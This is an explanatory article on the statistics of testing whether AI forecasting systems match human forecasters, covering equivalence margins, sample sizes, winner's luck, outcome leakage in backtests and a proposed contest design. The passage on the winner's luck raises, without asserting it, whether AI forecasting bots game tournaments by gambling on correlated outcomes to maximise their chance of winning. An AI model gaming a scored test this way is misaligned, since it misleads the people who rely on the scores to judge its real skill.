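A test of whether two groups are equally good can use a margin so wide that almost anyone passes. In 2024, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised four papers, including one in which Schoenegger and colleagues claimed that the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 questions. The study treated two groups as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so someone who answered 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would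 be within the margin. FutureSearch puts superforecasters at 0.146 and ordinary participants at 0.195 on Good Judgment Open, so those two groups would also count as equally good.

FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and acknowledges that much of its work would become obsolete if simple chatbots could forecast this well, but its arithmetic is correct.

A margin that sounds strict can still permit large errors. On Metaculus's scale, a bot team that trails the Pros by 5 points gives about 95% as much probability as they do to what happened. The table shows how large the bots' errors could be at that margin if the Pros know the true chance of every event and the bots always err in the same direction.

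| Average deficit | Bots' forecast when the true chance is 50% | Bots' forecast when the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% | 15% |
| 3 points | 62% | 19% |
| 5 points | 65% | 22% |

Suppose a company withdraws its staff from a country whenever the risk of a coup exceeds 20%. If the true risk is 10%, forecasters who trail by 5 points could cause a needless evacuation, while those who trail by 3 would not. A margin of 5 points is therefore too wide for this company, but another company might accept it to get forecasts within minutes.

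Drug trials often use a different rule, which requires a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's known benefit. In the first ForecastBench round, superforecasters beat the public by 0.025 Brier points. Under this rule, researchers would have to show that an AI system trails superforecasters by less than about 0.0125 points.

Another of the four papers, by Halawi and colleagues, would have failed this test. Their system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, yet the abstract describes the system as nearing the crowd. FutureSearch considers this the best of the four papers but points out that the paper treats a difference of 0.02 as large elsewhere.

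Researchers need to publish the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, people can choose the margin that supports the conclusion they want. In spring 2026, a 5-point margin would have supported a claim of parity, but a 3-point margin would not have.

### How many questions a test needs

Scores on single questions in the spring comparison had a standard deviation of about 18.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

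(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2² / d²

questions. The table also shows how many it takes to establish parity with the same probability when the two sides are in fact equal.

| Difference or margin | Questions to detect the difference | Questions to establish parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 110 |
| 3 points | 290 | 310 |
| 2 points | 650 | 710 |
| 1 point | 2,600 | 2,800 |

Metaculus would need about 26 tournaments the size of the spring one to reliably detect a 1-point lead. At three a year, that would take almost nine years, and the systems would have changed many times by then.

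These figures assume that the questions are independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that one event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, can affect nearly every question in a set. If questions come in groups of five and the scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2, a study needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many questions, or about 4,700 instead of 2,600.

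### The winner's luck

When many bots compete, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for the bots' true skill and 6 points for luck over a tournament. Skill then accounts for 3² / (3² + 6²), or 20%, of the variance in scores. A bot that finishes 15 points above the field average can be expected to finish only about 3 points above it in the next tournament.

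Metaculus avoids most of this problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team. But those questions cover the same months as the test, so a bot that happened to be right about one major event could score better on both sets.

Paleka and colleagues explain how this can reward gambling. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 20 other events has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win gives every event 90%. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, an average of 0.41. The gambler is a much worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time. If several bots gamble and pick different candidates, one of them will almost certainly finish first.

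The winner of a forecasting contest for 2022 admitted to choosing answers that maximised the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI systems do this, since their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. The best protection is to test the same system in separate periods with different major events.

### Teams, tools and question mix

Several other choices can reverse a verdict. In spring, for example, the bots nearly matched the Pros as a team but not as individuals.

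Differences in search tools can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave language models search results from four commercial services. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. If bots and people use different sources, a comparison may therefore measure the quality of those sources rather than forecasting skill.

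The mix of questions can also decide who wins. In spring, the bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions and trailed by about 2.8 on the others. If half the questions had been numeric and these averages had held, the bots would have finished about 0.3 points ahead. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half the questions came from one database of armed conflicts, so a high score on it may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting elections or technology.

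The choice of score matters most for rare events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the toss-ups, for an overall Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster has the better overall score, about 0.10, but the first would be more useful to someone buying insurance against disasters.

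Testing forecasts of rare events also takes many questions. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster gives it 1% while another gives it 3%. An insurer who relied on the second forecast would charge three times the fair premium, but the forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, the better forecaster leads by about 0.9 points on average. Detecting this lead reliably would take roughly 1,100 such questions, and only about 11 of the events would happen.

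### The trouble with past questions

Live tests are slow, so many researchers backtest AI systems by asking them about past events and trying to hide the outcomes. Information about the outcomes can still leak in several ways.

Knowing that a question has been resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher gave a model that question in 2025 and already knew the answer, the answer had to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

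Questions that researchers write from later news articles can also give away their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak programs could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset right by using shortcuts.

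Search engines leak information too. A page may keep its original date after someone updates it, and today's ranking reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. Another paper that FutureSearch criticised, by Hsieh and colleagues, relied on Google's date filter. It compared people's forecasts from 15 April 2024 with AI forecasts made on an unspecified later date.

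Checking what the model learned in training is harder. Developers publish a training cutoff, but some models' training data seems to include slightly later events. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events that happened after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint trace in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the model gives 70% and scores 0.09, which is three-quarters less error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the general form of this pattern in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

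Researchers commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the older questions, which researchers would usually take as a sign of leakage. The difference probably arises because a model's training data is less out of date for events near its cutoff than for events a year later.

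Zhang and Stadie proved that a researcher can't separate leakage from this effect using scores from one model alone, however many there are. The researcher also needs an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events. When Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. As with a finding of parity, that result doesn't rule out a small amount of leakage.

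### Freezing the evidence

Newer benchmarks are designed to preserve what a forecaster could have known at the time. For ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues chose 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days, they searched for news about each question and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, AI systems could read the saved results in order, as if the questions were still open.

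Tao and colleagues also repeated the searches with date filters after the questions had resolved. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results nearly revealed the outcome. This casts doubt on any backtest that relies on an ordinary search engine with a date limit.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) let their AI systems search both an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and live web pages that another model had screened for later information. The screening model wasn't given the question or its answer, so it couldn't favour pages that supported the correct answer. It withheld 16% of the pages. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from search, so later information leaking through the live web can't explain most of it.

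The two benchmarks give different results for how AI systems compare with traders. Every model that Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market price. Wang and colleagues found that the leading systems about matched it, with the best three slightly ahead. The systems in Wang's study could choose their own searches and read more pages, which may have helped. But only 54 of the study's questions had a market price, far too few to show that the systems match the market to within a useful margin. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their questions were written by AI systems that could see the outcomes.

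### Experts who use AI

An AI system can beat experts who work alone and still be less accurate than experts who use it. Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters who use AI.

The broadest evidence on teams of people and AI is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while teams tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Teams did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

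Most of those experiments used older AI systems, but the newer trials of doctors using language models show a similar pattern. A likely reason is that people can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Combining forecasts with a formula avoids that decision, and combining judgments helped on BrainBench, the neuroscience test. A fair test of experts with AI should therefore include experts who consult the AI freely and a formula that averages the experts' independent forecasts with the AI's. If neither beats the AI alone, the experts add nothing to its accuracy.

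### A test that could show outperformance

Hatch has invited AI companies to a contest in which both sides would get the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. No company had accepted when he wrote in July 2026. The following design adds the details needed for a clear verdict:

1. The organisers publish a margin of 3 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, along with their analysis plan, before the first question opens.
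2. They choose a team of ten bots from results in an earlier period, then have the developers freeze the systems. Nobody may replace a bot or its underlying model during the test.
3. Independent writers produce 1,000 questions over a year, with fixed shares for each topic and question type. Questions that depend on the same event count as a group in the analysis.
4. Every question goes to the bots, to a team of ten top forecasters without AI, and to a similar team that may use any AI system, including the bots' own forecasts. The human teams may discuss and update their forecasts.
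5. Everyone has access to the same search services and the same deadline. The organisers save all search results, so that other researchers can replay the test with newer models.
6. The main comparison uses the head-to-head score. The organisers also report Brier scores and calibration, with separate results for rare events.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies also list any ways information could still leak. In a live test, the main risk is that a bot could find the human teams' forecasts, so the organisers would have to keep these private until each question closed.

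If the scores varied as much as in spring 2026, and overlap between questions raised the number needed by half, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The organisers could then apply these rules to the comparison with each human team:

| Bot team's score | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | Better than the experts by more than the margin |
| Above 1.4 | Better than the experts |
| Between −1.8 and 1.8 | Equivalent within 3 points |
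| Below −1.4 | Worse than the experts |

A score of 1.6 would meet two of these conditions, because the bots would be better than the experts but by too little to matter. If the bots' true lead were 2 points, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

The main burden would be on the forecasters' time. The Pros answered about one question a day in spring, and 1,000 questions in a year is almost three a day. Three teams of each kind could split the questions and keep to the spring pace, which would take 60 forecasters in all.
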